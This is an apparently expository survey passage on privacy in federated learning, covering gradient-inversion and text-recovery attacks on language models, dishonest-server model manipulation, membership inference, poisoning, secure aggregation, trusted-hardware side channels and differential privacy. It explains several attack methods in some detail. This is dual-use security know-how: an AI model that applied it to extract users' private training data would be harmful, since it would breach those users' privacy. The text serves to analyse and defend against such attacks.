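They regard added layers as the easiest case. A client that already has its own copy of the model's code will load only parameters that fit it, and common software either reports an error or ignores the extra layer. This argument works well for a hospital that has installed an agreed model, but it is much weaker for a system like Google's from 2019, where phones download the training plan along with the model.

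Parameters set by hand are also fairly easy to recognise. A pass-through filter has one large entry and zeros elsewhere, so a client can compare each filter's largest entry with the sum of the others. The usual quick version of this check covers only the first convolutional layer, so it would miss the attack by Gong and colleagues, which has random weights there and pass-through filters in the later layers. To catch it, a client would have to check every layer.

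In another check, the client computes the gradient for each of its examples separately, then divides the size of the largest by the combined size of the others. A result above 1 suggests that the model has singled out one example. Wang and Li found that this check fails against the brightness layer, which scored close to 0 because it separates many examples at once, so no single one dominates. A client could still detect the layer from its weights, which are the same for every neuron. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the server could shuffle the neurons and mix in random ones, but a client could still find the identical neurons by comparing each one with the rest.

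The hardest attack to detect is SEER, which Garov and colleagues published in 2024. The server trains the altered model together with a secret decoder instead of setting the weights by hand, so the weights look like the product of ordinary training. SEER can extract one picture, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512. It isolates a single picture over 90% of the time, compared with at best about 37% for a fixed bin.

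Wang and Li attribute this success to batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over the whole batch. These averages let the network respond to the darkest picture in the current batch, whatever its actual brightness. Many newer networks instead use layer normalisation, which handles each example separately. Wang and Li also argue that a FedAvg client's many training steps would overwrite the server's carefully chosen settings.

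Both arguments are plausible, but Wang and Li ran no experiment on SEER with layer normalisation or with FedAvg. They cite Garov and colleagues' finding that SEER becomes much less effective after five rounds of FedSGD, which suggests that training weakens the manipulation. But a dishonest server can send a freshly altered model in any round, so the protection depends on how many training steps the client takes before it replies, which may be only a few if the client has little data.

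They also propose a general detector. Before its normal training, the client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and tracks the mean, spread and largest value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target. For each of these statistics it computes

Z = (current value − average of earlier values) / (standard deviation of earlier values)

and it refuses to take part if any Z is too large. An honest ResNet-18, a common image network, stayed below 4,000 throughout training. Under an attack that alters the final layer to isolate one class of picture, Z reached almost 100 billion.

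That is a clear separation, but it covers one attack on one network, and the gradient check already catches that attack. Wang and Li report no false-alarm rate and no results for the detector against SEER or the brightness layer. The honest model was also trained on pooled data, so we don't know how much the scores would vary across clients whose data differ. The check took under a second, but on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card.

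Wang and Li make a good case that a client who carefully checks the server's parameters can catch the hand-built attacks. Many attack papers assume that clients don't check. Diana and colleagues, for example, state that their clients apply the server's parameters without verifying them. A hospital can write its own checks, but the owner of a phone usually can't, and if the company that runs the server also writes the app, the company would be checking itself.

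### How a client can recover other clients' text

A client can work out a round's average gradient, G, from two successive global models, and it knows its own contribution. With c clients in a plain average, the average gradient of the others is

R = (c × G − own gradient) / (c − 1)

If four clients, including the attacker, have an average gradient of 0.10 for some parameter and the attacker's is 0.25, the attacker can calculate that the other three average (0.40 − 0.25) / 3 = 0.05. The attacker can do this while following the protocol, and encrypting individual updates doesn't prevent it, because every client has to receive the new model.

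DAGER's test stops working when the number of tokens reaches the model's hidden dimension. R often exceeds this limit because it mixes the text of several clients. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* describes a four-step method for overcoming the limit.

The embedding table's gradient clearly shows which tokens are in a client's training data, as long as the model has a separate output table. In the main test, this method found 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives.

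To build candidate sentences, the attacker starts from each token in turn, adds one token at a time and keeps the four most promising versions. The attacker judges each version by how fluent it is according to the language model and by the gradient of the model's output table, which has a row for each token. If a client's text contained "mat" after "the cat sat on the", the gradient's row for "mat" includes the model's internal summary of those five words. The attacker runs the same model on the partial sentence and checks whether the resulting summary points in the same direction as the row.

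**Verify each candidate.** The attacker computes the gradient that the sentence would produce on its own and compares it with R, one token at a time. If g is the computed gradient for a token and r is the matching part of R, the multiplier that fits best is

β = (g · r) / (g · g)

For g = (2, 1) and r = (0.02, 0.01), the multiplier β is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. A sentence that was in the training data contributes to all its tokens in the same proportion, so their multipliers should agree. Values of 0.010, 0.010 and 0.010 support a candidate, while 0.010, 0.035 and −0.002 count against it. Some tokens of a real training sentence will have different multipliers because they also occur in other sentences, so the attack requires only three to match. One of the three must be near the end of the sentence, so that the attack doesn't accept the first half as the whole.

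The attacker subtracts the gradient of each verified sentence, multiplied by its β, from R and repeats the process. This leaves less text in the mixture, so the attacker can detect sentences that were too faint before.

The main test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and four clients, each with 32 film-review passages cut to at most 16 tokens. The table shows how many of the 128 passages the attack recovered word for word, both in this test and when the researchers changed one part of it.

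| Change to the main test | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Attack stops after the first pass | 51 |
| No fluency score | 48 |
| No comparison with the output table | 0 |
| Clients clip their gradients | 100 |
| Clients add random noise, at any level tested | 0 |
| Server weights clients by amount of data | 101 |
| Server uses the FedAdam rule | 0 |

Repeated removal nearly doubled the yield, from 51 to 100. Clipping, which shortens a gradient that exceeds a set length, made no difference. It changes every multiplier by the same factor, so they still match. Recovery was also the same across 20 combinations of local training steps and learning rates.

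Noise stopped the attack completely, but as with DAGER, this may be due more to a strict matching rule than to the strength of the defence. FedAdam rescales each parameter's change separately, which in the first round leaves little more than the sign of the gradient. The researchers warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

The paper's main result is exact recovery of up to 80.2% of passages from mixtures whose token count is up to four times the model's hidden dimension. In its tests, that ratio corresponds to GPT-J-6B with 16 clients, each training on 64 short passages. Recovery falls as the mixture grows. It was a little over 40% for Pythia-160M with 512 reviews of eight tokens each, and approached zero in the largest tests, which went up to 65,536 tokens.

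The paper also claims 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepts is correct. This is true of the short film reviews but not of longer passages. On emails from Enron, precision was 80% for passages of up to 64 tokens and 66.7% for passages of up to 96. At the 96-token limit, a third of the accepted passages were therefore wrong, and an attacker couldn't tell which ones.

Enron emails may also have been unusually easy to recover. The attack recovered 123 of 128 short email passages and 117 of 128 medical ones, compared with 100 film reviews. The Pile, a public collection used to train both Pythia and GPT-J, includes Enron emails and medical papers, so the fluency score may have favoured text the models had already seen. An attacker would not have this advantage with a hospital's private notes.

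The full attack works only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which the attention and feed-forward parts of each block read the same input. In the first block of such a model, the feed-forward part's input depends only on the current token, so the attacker can calculate that input for every token and work out what training signal each one received. This succeeds only if the number of different tokens doesn't exceed the width of the feed-forward layer, which is a looser limit than the hidden dimension. In most other language models, the feed-forward part reads the output of attention, which also depends on the context. A reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across its tests on GPT-2, and 38 of them were correct. It recovered 7 of 32 sentences from Mistral-7B.

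DAGER and SOMP recovered no passage exactly in any of these tests. This is partly because DAGER cannot recover a passage's final token, so it scores zero on exact recovery even when every other token is right. The new attack also did better in almost all settings on measures that give partial credit.

Small groups of institutions that fine-tune a whole model on little text are most at risk from this attack. Tests on one data-centre graphics card took about a minute with 32 passages and 11 to 19 minutes with 64.

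### Membership and property inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was used to train a model. It can reveal private information even if the attacker never recovers the text itself. For example, if a model is trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals the diagnosis. The attacker must already have the record, or at least a good guess at it.

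Two papers from 2019 showed that other clients can also infer whether a record was used in training. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recounts a passive and an active version of the attack, both described by Nasr and colleagues. A passive attacker observes the updates and trains a second model to recognise the traces that training records leave. An active attacker changes its own update to raise the global model's loss on the record it is testing for. If another client has that record, its training lowers the loss again in later rounds; otherwise the loss tends to stay high.

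Melis and colleagues studied property inference, in which the attacker tries to infer a property of a client's data as a whole. The attacker prepares some data with the property and some without, computes gradients for both on the current global model, and checks which gradients the observed update more closely resembles. The property may be unrelated to the model's task. In one example, the attacker could tell when a certain person first appeared in the photographs used to train a gender classifier.

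### Poisoning the model to make it leak more

The active attack of 2019 is a mild form of poisoning, and a server that looks for unusual updates might reject it. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, designed a version that hides better. The attacker gives the records it is curious about wrong labels and computes a gradient on them. It then adds a second gradient, from correctly labelled examples, as camouflage:

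malicious update = α × (gradient on mislabelled records) + (camouflage gradient)

The attacker chooses the camouflage examples and the number α to make its update as different as possible from honest updates, while keeping the angle between them no larger than the largest angle between any two honest updates. A server that discards outliers may then exclude an honest client instead, which is the scapegoat in the paper's title. If the global model still classifies a mislabelled record correctly, the attacker concludes that another client is training on that record with the right label.

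With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the new attack identified membership correctly for 91.3% of records, compared with 72.7% for the 2019 active attack and 58.0% for a passive one. On Texas hospital records, it reached 89.7%. These figures are optimistic, because Mo and colleagues report each attack's best round, which a real attacker could not identify. Their main tests also let the attacker see every honest client's update. When the attacker saw only the updates of clients it controlled, accuracy on the hospital records was still 84.3%. Accuracy fell as the number of clients rose from 8 to 30 with a single attacker among them, so the attack should be much weaker among thousands of phones.

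Mo and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server drops the updates with the largest average angle to the rest. This cut the attack's accuracy from 91.3% to 71.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 89.7% to 80.3% on the hospital records.

Yue and colleagues used poisoning to help reconstruct other clients' pictures. Gradients generally reveal more about the data early in training, when the model still makes large errors, so a client that slows training prolongs this stage. In their experiments, one of ten clients sent reversed gradients, random noise, or updates trained on mislabelled pictures with a planted pattern. It then searched for pictures that would explain the change in the global model. All three kinds of poisoning reduced the reconstruction error, and reversed gradients generally reduced it most.

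They also found that defences can make clients' data easier to reconstruct. When a server discards suspicious updates, it averages fewer together, so each remaining update is less hidden. The noise that clients add for privacy can also slow training, and in the first 20 rounds stronger noise sometimes made reconstruction easier. Yue and colleagues report that a badly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10 to 15%.

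Poisoning itself had little effect in the cases with exact figures. After ten rounds with a common way of setting the model's starting parameters, planting a pattern reduced the average pixel error from 0.291 to 0.278 on handwritten digits and from 0.392 to 0.388 on pictures of clothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an all-black picture would have an error of about 0.33 on the digits, so the reconstructions were rough even with poisoning. Reversed gradients also reduced the model's final accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1%, which any operator who tests the model would notice.

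## How secure aggregation hides individual updates

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the total of the clients' updates, which is all it needs to improve the global model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) described the protocol that Google later used on phones. Each client adds random numbers to its update before sending it, and the random numbers cancel out when the server adds up all the updates.

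### Masks that cancel

The protocol uses whole numbers modulo R, so it keeps only the remainder after dividing by R. Modulo 100, for example, 117 becomes 17 and −86 becomes 14. Real updates contain fractions and negative numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), an early version of the work, explains that clients therefore clip, scale and round their updates first.

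Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 3 and 9. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number called a mask: 40 for clients 1 and 2, 25 for clients 1 and 3, and 70 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the client listed first adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Number | Calculation | Sends (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 40 + 25 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 − 40 + 70 | 33 |
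| 3 | 9 | 9 − 25 − 70 | 14 |

The server adds 70, 33 and 14 to get 117, which is 17 modulo 100. This is the true total because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

The server can't work out anything else from the three messages. If the clients had held 10, 2 and 5 and used the masks 40, 20 and 71, it would have received the same numbers. For any three inputs that add up to 17, some set of masks would produce these messages, and all masks are equally likely, so the messages give no reason to prefer one such set of inputs over another.

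R has to be larger than any possible total. In the example, the total stays below 100 if no client's number exceeds 33. For a weighted average such as FedAvg, each client can multiply its update by its number of examples before masking it, and submit the number of examples as one more masked entry.

### How clients agree on masks

Phones generally can't contact each other directly, so they have to agree on secret masks through the server, using Diffie-Hellman key agreement. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. One client picks the private key 7 and publishes 5⁷ modulo 23, which is 17. Another picks the private key 3 and publishes 5³ modulo 23, which is 10. The first client then computes 10⁷ modulo 23, the second computes 17³ modulo 23, and both get 14. The server sees only 17 and 10. It could find the private keys by trial and error here, but nobody knows a practical way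 to do so with keys of realistic size.

The shared secret is short, while an update may have millions of entries. Both clients therefore use the secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches it into a mask as long as the update.

### Clients that drop out or reply late

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on masks. The server receives only 70 and 33, which add up to 3 modulo 100 instead of 8 because nothing cancels the masks 25 and 70. The server could request those masks from the remaining clients, but some of those clients might drop out before answering, and the server would then need their masks too.

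In case it drops out, each client splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other client. The method is Shamir's secret sharing, in which any t shares recover the key and fewer than t reveal nothing about it. If t is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. It takes two points to determine the line. Higher thresholds use curves. The clients encrypt the shares for each other, so the server can deliver them but cannot read them. When a client drops out, the server collects t shares of its key, recomputes the client's masks and removes them from the total.

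This creates a new risk for slow clients. Suppose the server gives up on client 3 and recovers its masks, and then the client's message, 14, arrives. The server can compute 14 + 25 + 70 = 109, which gives it the client's number, 9. A dishonest server could do this to any client by pretending that the client had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a private mask, which it chooses alone, and splits the seed for this mask into shares as well. If client 3's private mask is 50, it sends 64 instead of 14. The server can ask the other clients for shares of client 3's key if client 3 dropped out, or for shares of its private mask's seed if it survived, but an honest client never hands over both. If the 64 arrives after the server has recovered client 3's key, the server can remove the masks that client 3 shared with others and get 59, but the private mask still hides the 9. In a normal round,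 the server recovers the private masks of all the clients that replied and subtracts them from the total.

Dropouts slow the protocol because, for each missing client, the server has to regenerate a mask for every surviving one. In Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype, with 500 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server computed for 2 seconds when no clients dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. Data transfer increases more modestly, with each client transferring 1.73 times as much as it would without protection when there are 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per update.

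Each client's work also grows in proportion to the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes a later protocol in which this work grows far more slowly. Daly and colleagues report that Google has since deployed another successor, Willow.

### What the protocol guarantees

An honest-but-curious server can pool its information with any group of fewer than t clients and still learn only the total of the other clients' updates. If fewer than t clients stay to the end, the server doesn't learn the total either. Clients that collude without the server learn nothing from the protocol about anyone else, though they receive the new global model.

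A dishonest server can lie about who has dropped out. It might tell some clients that client 3 survived and others that it vanished, in order to collect both kinds of share. It needs t of each, or 2t in total, but n honest clients will give it at most n, so a threshold above n/2 prevents the attack. A client that colludes with the server can hand over both of its shares. With c colluding clients, the condition is therefore

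2t > n + c

With 300 clients, a threshold of 201 protects against a dishonest server that colludes with up to 99 of them. Any total the server obtains includes updates from at least 102 honest clients, and the round can still finish if 99 clients drop out. This version of the protocol adds a round in which clients sign the list of remaining clients, so that the server can't give them different lists.

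The guarantee against a dishonest server also requires clients to know that the keys they receive belong to real clients. Otherwise the server could invent all 299 of a victim's partners, collect every share and unmask the victim's update. Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public register of keys in which the server can't impersonate honest clients. But a register doesn't help much if the company running the server can enrol fake phones. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) still describes fake clients as a "major challenge" for secure aggregation.

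The protocol doesn't guarantee that the total is correct. If client 2 submits 30 instead of 3, the server gets 44 and can't tell who inflated it. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest repeating the round with other clients if the total is obviously wrong, but acknowledge that a client could double its real values without anyone noticing. Cryptographers have developed ways to check an update without seeing it.

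### What the total still reveals

A total can contain private information. If the total for a keyboard model shows that someone typed an unusual word, the server knows that a client in the group typed it, but not which one. If the word is a surname, however, it could help identify the person. The attack on other clients' text showed that entire sentences can also be recovered after averaging.

Comparing totals from different rounds can reveal individual updates. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) discusses an earlier attack of this kind by Lam and colleagues. The attack works only if the server sends out the same model every round, clients train on the same data every time, and the attacker has extra information about who took part. Phones that join only once are safe from it.

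### Sending different models to different clients

Pasquini and colleagues' attack takes a single round, needs no fake clients, and does not break the cryptography. The server sends the real model to one target and a sabotaged model to everyone else. In the sabotaged model, the weights that feed each ReLU are zero and the biases are zero or negative, so the ReLUs always output zero and the gradient is zero whatever data the client has.

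In the example above, clients 1 and 2 would now submit 0 while client 3 still submits 9. The protocol works as designed and gives the server a total of 9, which is client 3's update. The attack works equally well with a million other clients, since their updates add up to zero. It also works with FedAvg, because a model with no gradient stays the same however many training steps the client takes. Once the server has the target's update, it can use any of the reconstruction methods that work on a single client's update.

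The other clients can easily detect that their gradients are zero. If they all withdraw, too few remain to complete the protocol and the server receives nothing. But the target receives an ordinary model, so its protection depends on the other clients.

A subtler version sabotages as few as two parameters. The server trains the target's model so that these parameters have a non-zero gradient only when a chosen picture is in the batch, and it makes their gradient always zero in everyone else's model. The total for the two parameters then shows whether the target has the picture. In tests on a small image network with three sets of pictures, overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 and above 96% in the worst case. All the errors were false alarms, some of which came from similar-looking pictures. Clients can't reliably detect this version because honest training also produces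 many zero gradients.

Clients can prevent both versions by checking that they all received the same model, a defence that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also recommend. They can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the model. Because the server relays their messages and could replace the hashes, clients have to sign them, which again requires a trustworthy register of keys. The check doesn't stop the server from sending the same altered model to everyone. A layer that sorts pictures by brightness, for example, could still separate some photographs in the total, though the server wouldn't know whose they were.

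### Training without a central server

In decentralised training, each participant, or node, averages its model with those of a few neighbours. Secure aggregation can hide the neighbours' individual models, but *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed that colluding nodes can sometimes recover them.

In a sparse network, nodes receive different averages of overlapping groups, whereas with a central server everyone works from the same total. Colluding nodes can sometimes combine these averages to recover individual updates. Suppose two honest nodes hold x and y, and two colluding nodes receive x + y = 14 and x + 2y = 23. If the colluding nodes share these results, they can subtract the first equation from the second to get y = 9, and therefore x = 5. They can do this while following the protocol.

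In practice, the problem is harder because the attackers don't know the weights (1 and 2 in this example). But the weights become small whole numbers when scaled up, and the same weights apply to every entry of the models. Cryptographers call this the hidden subset sum problem, or the hidden linear combination problem when the weights can be larger than 1. Yu and colleagues get a pool of possible weights using lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors among all the whole-number combinations of a given set. The attackers discard combinations that don't fit what they know about the network, and solve the equations with the rest.

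The table shows results from 100 random networks for each setting.

| Nodes | Links | Colluding nodes | Networks where the pool held all the true weights | Average size of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 6 | 98% | 1,497 |
| 10 | 20 | 7 | 92% | 88 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | 100% | 18 |
| 20 | 40 | 14 | 72% | 4,053 |
| 20 | 40 | 16 | 97% | 328 |

The success rates overstate how often the attackers get a single answer, because several combinations of weights may fit. But some of the wrong combinations also produced recognisable pictures. In a test on tweets, the correct weights recovered "Where are all the banana slugs?" word for word.

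More than half the nodes colluded in all these tests, and the attack needs at least as many colluding nodes as honest ones in the part of the network it targets. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when all nodes start from the same known model. In later rounds it recovers the honest nodes' models after local training, but not the change that training made. It also fails if every node is connected to every other with equal weights, because all nodes then receive the same average. The attack is therefore a reason for caution with sparse networks, but it isn't evidence against the server-based protocol.

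Adding random noise to each average prevented full recovery, even when Yu and colleagues adapted the attack to tolerate small errors. When nodes instead added noise to their own models before averaging, the attackers could still find the weights, and only the noise protected the models.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to add numbers while they remain encrypted. Given encrypted versions of 5, 3 and 9, it can compute an encrypted 17, which only the holder of the secret key can read. Clients don't need to agree on masks, so the server has no leftover masks to remove when a client drops out. But clients have to trust the key holder not to collude with the server, because a key that decrypts the total can usually decrypt individual updates too. Splitting the key among several parties reduces this risk. Pasquini and colleagues' attack would still work if the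 server sees the decrypted total, because it depends on what the clients submit and not on how the server adds it up.

The extra computation that homomorphic encryption requires depends heavily on how the data are divided. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a dissertation in which Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel split about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals. Encryption added about 30% to the computation when each hospital had different patients, which is the usual arrangement in federated learning. It added about 450% when hospitals held different information about the same patients, and 1,200% in the most complicated arrangement. Diagnostic accuracy stayed between about 97% and 99.9%. The 30% figure suggests that homomorphic encryption is practical for a small group of hospitals, but Zorz warns that real data and networks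 tend to increase the overhead.

### Trusted execution environments

The large phone systems have switched to trusted execution environments instead. This isolated hardware, which Gboard's new system uses, decrypts the clients' data and does ordinary arithmetic on it. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program it is running to prove which program it is. Clients then have to trust the processor's maker, such as AMD or Intel, instead of a group of other clients.

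Meta's Papaya system, described in 2022, used Intel hardware to add up gradients that phones had computed. Eichner and colleagues point out that outsiders couldn't verify the system. In their design for Google, each phone encrypts its upload and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's software and the list appear in a public log.

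Google first used this design for statistics. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) reports that the design helped Gboard discover words missing from its dictionary, and describes model training as a promising next step. Gboard's new training system uses the same design. Daly and colleagues report that an English model took three weeks, compared with two months for the previous production model.

The hardware alone doesn't stop the operator from misusing permitted programs. An operator could run the same program repeatedly and average away the random noise that protects its results. To prevent this, the key service records each program's progress. If a program that releases a model every 10 rounds crashes in round 206, it can restart from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. An operator could also combine one real client's update with updates from clients that are all fake. The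 noise still limits what the total reveals about the real client, and auditors can check the published code to confirm that the program adds the noise.

Eichner and colleagues argue that users' privacy is safe as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody on the operator's side exploits its flaws. However, they exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor and side channels (clues such as timing or message size that leak from a computation). These exclusions matter because the operator or its data-centre provider has physical control of the machines.

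Google's researchers have since found side channels in their own platform. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, considered an insider who wants to know one user's contribution to a count of apps by phone type. The insider fills the count with fake users who all report apps on Android. If the real user reports Reddit on Android, which is already in the count, one machine sends another an encrypted message of 190 bytes. If the user reports Reddit on an iPhone, the count needs a new row and the message is 217 bytes. The insider can tell the two cases apart by the message's length, without decrypting anything. Memory use leaks similar information, because the program reserves more space when the number of rows passes a certain limit.

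Google now pads these messages by a random amount, and Bell-Clark and colleagues propose randomising when the program reserves more memory. They list four other side channels as open problems: message timing, the memory locations where a program reads or writes data, the locations it fetches instructions from, and the pattern of changes in memory. The last arises because AMD's hardware always encrypts the same content at the same location in the same way, so an insider with full control of the host machine can see when the content changes.

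Bell-Clark and colleagues studied counts and sums, not model training. A model update has the same number of entries whatever the client's data, so message length probably reveals less during training. Memory access could still be a problem for language models, since a program reads a different row of the embedding table for each word.

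## How clipping and noise limit what updates reveal

Secure aggregation and trusted hardware restrict who can read an update, but not what the finished model reveals. If one person's surname has a noticeable effect on a keyboard model, anyone with a copy of the model may be able to recover the name. Differential privacy limits how much each person's data can change the model. Federated learning applies it by shortening large updates and adding random noise to the total of all updates.

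### What epsilon and delta mean

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks one person's data. Because training involves random noise, either dataset could produce many different models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[model trained on D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained on D′ is in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. S could be, for example, all the models that suggest a certain surname. If epsilon (ε) is 0.1, one person's data can make that outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 for an ε of 1 and about 22,000 for an ε of 10. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability that allows for rare outcomes beyond this limit. Google sets it to 10⁻¹⁰ for its keyboard models.

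A survey technique from 1965 works the same way. To answer a sensitive question, each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again, and the second flip determines whether they say yes or no. They give their true answer three times out of four, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. ε is therefore the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

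In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) stresses two properties of differential privacy that most other privacy measures lack. Later use of the model cannot weaken the guarantee unless someone goes back to the private data. If a second program uses the same data, the combined privacy loss can be calculated.

### Protecting one example or a whole client

The scope of the guarantee depends on what D′ leaves out. If D′ leaves out one training example, the guarantee covers a single message or medical scan. Someone who typed 500 messages gets weak protection, because the privacy losses can add up. An ε of 0.1 per message allows an ε of up to 50 for the person.

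Differential privacy for Google's keyboard models protects all the data on one device. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is the same as protecting all of a user's data only if the user has one device.

Example-level protection usually makes more sense for hospitals. A hospital's participation is rarely secret, and hiding the entire contribution of one hospital out of four would take so much noise that the model would be of little use. To protect individual records, a hospital can clip the gradient of each patient's record, sum the clipped gradients and add noise to the total.

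### Private federated averaging, step by step

Each client trains as usual and then clips its update to a maximum length C. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of update)

If the clipping limit C is 1, a client with an update of length 4 divides every entry by 4, so (2.4, 3.2) becomes (0.6, 0.8). An update of length 0.5 stays the same. The server adds up the clipped updates and divides by the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, no single client can move the average by more than 0.001. Every client has equal weight, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating its number of examples. Clipping also limits the damage from a backdoor, provided that malicious clients can't skip it.

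Before dividing, the server adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the total. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier. If z is 7 and C is 1, the standard deviation is 7 in the total and 0.007 in the average.

In a model with a million parameters, the noise in the average has a length of about 7, compared with at most 1 for the average update. Training still works because the useful part of the updates, unlike the noise, points in a similar direction from round to round.

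More clients allow stronger privacy at the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 clients and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 clients and a multiplier of 7. The models were about equally accurate, and the noise in the average update was the same, at about 0.0011 times the clipping limit. But in the larger group, the sum of the updates contained 13 times as much noise to mask each client's contribution.

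### Adding up the loss over many rounds

A client that takes part in several rounds loses some privacy in each. Engineers often track the loss with a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which uses a single number, ρ. If the noise in each round is independent, the loss for a client that takes part in k rounds is

ρ = k / (2z²)

With a multiplier of 7, four rounds cost 4/98, or about 0.04.

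The model is the sum of all the updates so far, so independent noise added in each round accumulates in it. Google therefore uses a family of methods called DP-FTRL, in which the noise added in later rounds cancels part of the earlier noise. This makes the model more accurate for a given level of privacy, but it also makes the privacy loss harder to calculate. Xu and colleagues trained their British English model with a noise multiplier of 7 and let each phone take part up to four times, and the model's ρ was 0.48.

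An older method, DP-SGD, gets much of its privacy from choosing participants at random. Google can't do this with phones, because it doesn't control when they are available. DP-FTRL instead needs a limit on how often each phone takes part and a minimum number of rounds between its turns. Gboard enforced this with a timer on each phone, set to between two and six days.

Programs called privacy accountants convert the total into ε. A standard formula gives

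ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Gboard's first formal guarantee had a ρ of 0.81. At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, a simple conversion gives an ε of 9.4. Google's more precise calculation gave 8.9 for the same model and noise.

### Who adds the noise

The table assumes 1,000 clients, a C of 1 and a noise multiplier of 7.

| Who adds the noise | Whom each client has to trust | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Each client, enough to hide its own update | Nobody else | 0.22 |
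| The server | The server, to add the noise and keep the exact total secret | 0.007 |
| All clients jointly, under secure aggregation | The protocol, and enough other clients to add their share | 0.007 |

In local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its update before sending it, which protects the update even from the server. But the standard deviation of the summed noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so 1,000 clients together add about 32 times as much noise as one. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Apple, describes local methods as provably limited in accuracy.

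Secure aggregation can hide individual updates from a server that adds the noise itself, but the server still sees the exact total before adding noise. Xu and colleagues trained two of more than twenty models this way, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, and found that training was notably slower.

Under the joint method, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.22, and the combined noise has the full standard deviation of 7. If half the clients leave out their share, that total falls to about 5, so a careful designer adds extra noise. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes Google's use of this method for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. The rounding that secure aggregation requires can make an update slightly longer than C, and the privacy calculation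 has to allow for this.

### Google's published guarantees

Google has published more about its keyboard models than any other company has about a comparable system. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported guarantees for more than 30 models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) later gave results for a new way of generating the noise. The table shows the second paper's best ε for each language.

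| Language | Estimated devices | Devices per round | Most rounds for one device | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 6,000 | 6 | 8.19 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 6,500 | 5 | 3.93 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 6,500 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 12,000 | 2 | 0.98 |

Brazil has enough phones to run large rounds while rarely using the same phone again. In Portugal, rounds of 6,000 phones would include every available phone after about 138 rounds. Training took 320 rounds, so phones would have to take part more than once.

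Differential privacy makes little difference to users of these small models. Xu and colleagues compared a private US English model with an earlier one trained without differential privacy. Users picked the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often, though its accuracy was 0.11% higher. Performance drops far more on larger tasks. Cyffers cites an accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet for a model trained entirely with differential privacy at an ε of 8, compared with about 90% for the best models trained without it.

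Google first trained the keyboard models on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds. The published ε doesn't cover those pages. Cyffers criticises this practice in research because the public data may overlap with the private data. The guarantees also apply to only one model at a time, cover only clients that follow the protocol, and leave out a modest amount of privacy lost while engineers tune the settings.

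In 2024, Daly and colleagues also pointed out that outsiders couldn't verify that the server added the noise. Gboard's new system, which trains inside trusted hardware, addresses this problem. Daly and colleagues explained in September 2026 that the published training program itself enforces the privacy limit. In their example, the program stops with an error if ρ would exceed 0.58.

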